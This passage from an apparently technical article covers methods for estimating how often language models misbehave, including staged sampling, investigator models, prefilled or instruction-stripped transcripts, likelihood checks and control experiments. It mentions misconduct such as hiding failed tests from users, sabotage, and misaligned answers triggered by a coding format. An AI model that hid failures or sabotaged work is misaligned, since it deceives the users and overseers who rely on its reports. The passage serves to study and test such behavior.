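The largest model in these tests had only 2.6 billion parameters, and small differences between the copy and the original grow over a long transcript. The copy's transcripts are also off-policy for the original model, so an evaluator can use them to estimate a rate but can't treat them as examples of the original model's own text.

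Eshra and colleagues apply staged sampling to the user's prompt. They test a set of prompts, keep those with the most severe responses, generate variations of them, and repeat with a higher severity threshold. The method uses only the model's responses and needs no prefill, so it works even with closed models that refuse prefills. The researchers ran it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find prompts that cause extremely long answers. The model writes its entire turn, but the prompts are artificial, so the estimated probabilities are not the rates at which such answers occur in real use.

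Evaluators can also train an *investigator model* to write texts that bring out a given behavior. By itself, a successful text shows only that the behavior is possible. An investigator can also provide a lower bound on how often the behavior occurs if the evaluator can compare the probability of each text under the investigator, $q(h)$, with its probability under a reference distribution, $p(h)$. This could be the tested model's own distribution of openings or a model of what users write. With $b(h)$ again the probability of misbehavior after text $h$, the overall rate $R$ satisfies

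$$\ln R \;\ge\; \sum_h q(h)\left[\ln b(h) - \ln\frac{q(h)}{p(h)}\right]$$

This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Suppose every text the investigator writes leads to misbehavior half the time, and its texts have a divergence of 6 nats from the reference distribution. The rate is then at least $0.5e^{-6}$, or about 0.12%. Averages of logarithms are much more stable than averages of importance weights, but the bound can be far below the true rate. For example, if the investigator has found only one of a hundred common routes to the behavior, its texts provide no information about the other 99. The bound also doesn't apply to real use if the reference distribution is a poor model of real users.

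### Removing the instruction that produced the text

An evaluator can easily get a transcript of misconduct in the model's own style by telling the model to misbehave, for example to hide any failed tests from the user, and then deleting that instruction from the transcript. The transcript can still be off-policy, because the model might almost never write it without the instruction. It may also contain traces of the instruction, such as a mention of "the requested approach" or misconduct with no apparent motive.

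Wang and colleagues produced the basic passages in their preference experiment this way. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 still denied writing about a third of the inserted reasoning, though perhaps partly because of the visible thinking tag.

An evaluator who has the model's weights can measure the problem. Let $c$ be the original context and $i$ the added instruction. The evaluator calculates the probability of the same tokens with and without the instruction, and averages the difference over transcripts:

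$$D = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(h \mid c, i) - \ln p(h \mid c)\big]$$

Some divergence is unavoidable, because a set of transcripts that all contain a rare behavior has to differ from the model's usual output. If the behavior has probability $P$ in the original context and every instructed transcript contains it, then

$$D = \ln\frac{1}{P} + D_S$$

where $D_S$ is the divergence from the transcripts in which the model shows the behavior without being asked. For a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 samples, $\ln(1/P)$ is 9.2 nats. Suppose the transcripts have 300 tokens and the instruction changes their log-probability by an average of 0.04 nats per token, or 12 nats in total. They are then only 2.8 nats from the model's natural examples, about the shift from choosing the best of 45. At 0.4 nats per token, the total is 120 nats, and the transcripts are almost certainly unlike anything the model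 would write when it misbehaves by itself.

If the evaluator doesn't know $P$, the same equation gives a lower bound on it, since $D_S$ can't be negative. A total of 12 nats means the behavior occurs at least $e^{-12}$ of the time, or about six times in a million.

For text from a person or another model, the evaluator can calculate the average log-probability per token under the tested model and compare it with the averages for a few hundred of that model's own responses in the same context. If those averages mostly fall between −0.9 and −0.5, an inserted passage at −2.4 is unusual for the model. The evaluator should also look for single tokens with very low probabilities, because one strange word in a long passage hardly changes the average. An unusually high average can also be a warning, since memorized and repetitive text scores high.

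Scores like these are more informative than an on-policy or off-policy label. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) study models that behave well in standard tests but badly when a prompt resembles harmful examples from their training. The researchers sampled harmless answers from GPT-4.1 and trained both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on them. The answers are on-policy for GPT-4.1 and off-policy for GPT-4o, but they are probably much closer to what GPT-4o would write than a person's answers would be. The likelihood of each answer under GPT-4o would measure that closeness.

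Most outside evaluators can't calculate these scores for closed models because they can't get the model's probabilities for text it didn't generate. They can use an open-weight model as a rough substitute, but text that is ordinary for one model may be unusual for another. They can also sample from the closed model in the original context and check whether it ever writes something similar, which is slower but tests the model being evaluated.

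### Repairing inserted text

If an evaluator has to use text the tested model didn't write, matching the model's style can make that text less conspicuous. Wang and colleagues found that detection fell when the passages imitated examples of the model's own responses.

Imitating the model's style probably does little to change how it acts, since a foreign style hardly affected resistance overall. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 3 Flash, which resisted the inserted openings 21 percentage points less often when GPT-4o-mini rewrote them. But imitation leaves the content unchanged, so an evaluator who fixes only the style may get a reassuringly low detection rate for text the model would still be very unlikely to write.

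Formatting traces are easier to remove. The evaluator can compare the raw requests of a prefilled session and a normal one, including turn markers, message IDs, tool-call formats and spacing. This would reveal hidden tags like those that Inspect added.

Format can also affect behavior directly. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions when it was instructed in a system prompt to answer as a Python string. The effect is probably much smaller in most models, which haven't been trained on harmful code. Still, an evaluator who pastes a chat answer into a coding template could change the measured rate of misaligned answers, even if the wording stays the same.

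Shorter prefills usually help because each inserted sentence may differ from what the tested model would have written. The evaluator can end the prefill a few steps before the decision being tested and let the model write the rest of the lead-up. Some runs will then avoid the intended situation, and the evaluator can record how many do and keep the others. This is rejection sampling, but every run still starts from text the model didn't write, which may influence the result. A very short prefill may also fail to create the situation.

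The table compares the methods. The number of samples in the first row assumes that the behavior has probability $P$.

| Method | Main cost | What it estimates | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | About $3/P$ samples for a 95% chance of one example | How often a state occurs and what the model does in it | Judge errors outnumber real cases, or no case appears |
| Best-of-N | $N$ samples per opening | Behavior after high-scoring openings | Changes the mix of openings and rarely reaches rare states |
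| Staged sampling | A few hundred samples per stage | How often a rare behavior occurs | Too few saved states, or routes that skip a stage |
| Milestones from prepared states | Repeated runs at each milestone | Success by one planned route | Misses other routes, and agents may not reach such states themselves |
| Expert choice | An expert's time at every step | Little, since estimates hardly tracked true rates | Uses the wrong weights |
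| Altered copy with weights | Access to the model's weights | Rate of a behavior for a fixed prompt | Weights become unstable in long transcripts |
| Forecasting | Many samples for each of several hundred requests | Highest risk in a larger set of requests | Depends on a few extreme values and on similar future requests |
| Investigator model | Training the investigator | Lower bound under a reference distribution | The bound may be far too low |
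| Removed instruction | About one sample per transcript | Behavior after those transcripts | The model may almost never write them unprompted |
| Edited foreign text | Little computing | Behavior after that text | Imitation hides improbable content |

Rejection sampling is the best choice when the evaluator can generate enough samples, because it requires the fewest assumptions. For rarer behavior, weighted ensemble sampling seems the most promising alternative, but researchers still need to show that it works for long agent sessions.

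### Controls and reporting

A percentage from a prefilled test is hard to interpret without knowing where the text came from and what the model does in comparable situations. An evaluator should report at least the following:

- **Source and likelihood.** The report should state who or what wrote the prefill, in which context and under which instructions, and how probable it is for the tested model. It should also give the number of different prefixes, since 500 runs from one prefix cover only one situation.
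- **Self-written controls.** The evaluator should save some of the tested model's own transcripts, cut them at similar points and run them through the same software. If the model behaves differently after its own replayed text than in uninterrupted sessions, the software or the test environment has changed something.
- **A same-direction control.** Some inserted text should come from the same foreign source but lead toward what the model normally does. In a sabotage test, this could be another model's record of honest work on the same task. If the tested model also acts strangely after that record, the misconduct in the main transcripts can't be the only cause.
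- **Detection and resistance.** The report should give these separately, along with the exact question used to measure detection and how often the model disowns its own text.
- **Results by length.** The evaluator should repeat the test with different amounts of inserted text. Longer prefills may contain more misconduct as well as more foreign text, so self-written transcripts of the same lengths are needed for comparison.

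Models differ in how often they raise false alarms by disowning their own text, which affects how to interpret a detection rate. In Wang and colleagues' preference experiment, Opus 4.5 never disowned its own text, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 disowned 4.0% of its own earlier turns and Gemini 3 Flash disowned 7.9% of its own reasoning. An 8% detection rate would therefore be evidence of some recognition in Opus and of almost none in Gemini.

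Controls need enough cases to reveal a difference. Wang and colleagues calculated that they needed 327 questions per model for a 95% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 60% from 50%. Most evaluators won't have 327 examples of serious misconduct written by the model they are testing, but they can use milder behavior that the model shows more often. For example, they could collect several hundred sessions in which the model skips a required check, then compare how it continues those sessions with how it continues another model's sessions containing the same omission. If its behavior differs greatly between the two sets, evaluators should expect another model's text to affect the sabotage test too.
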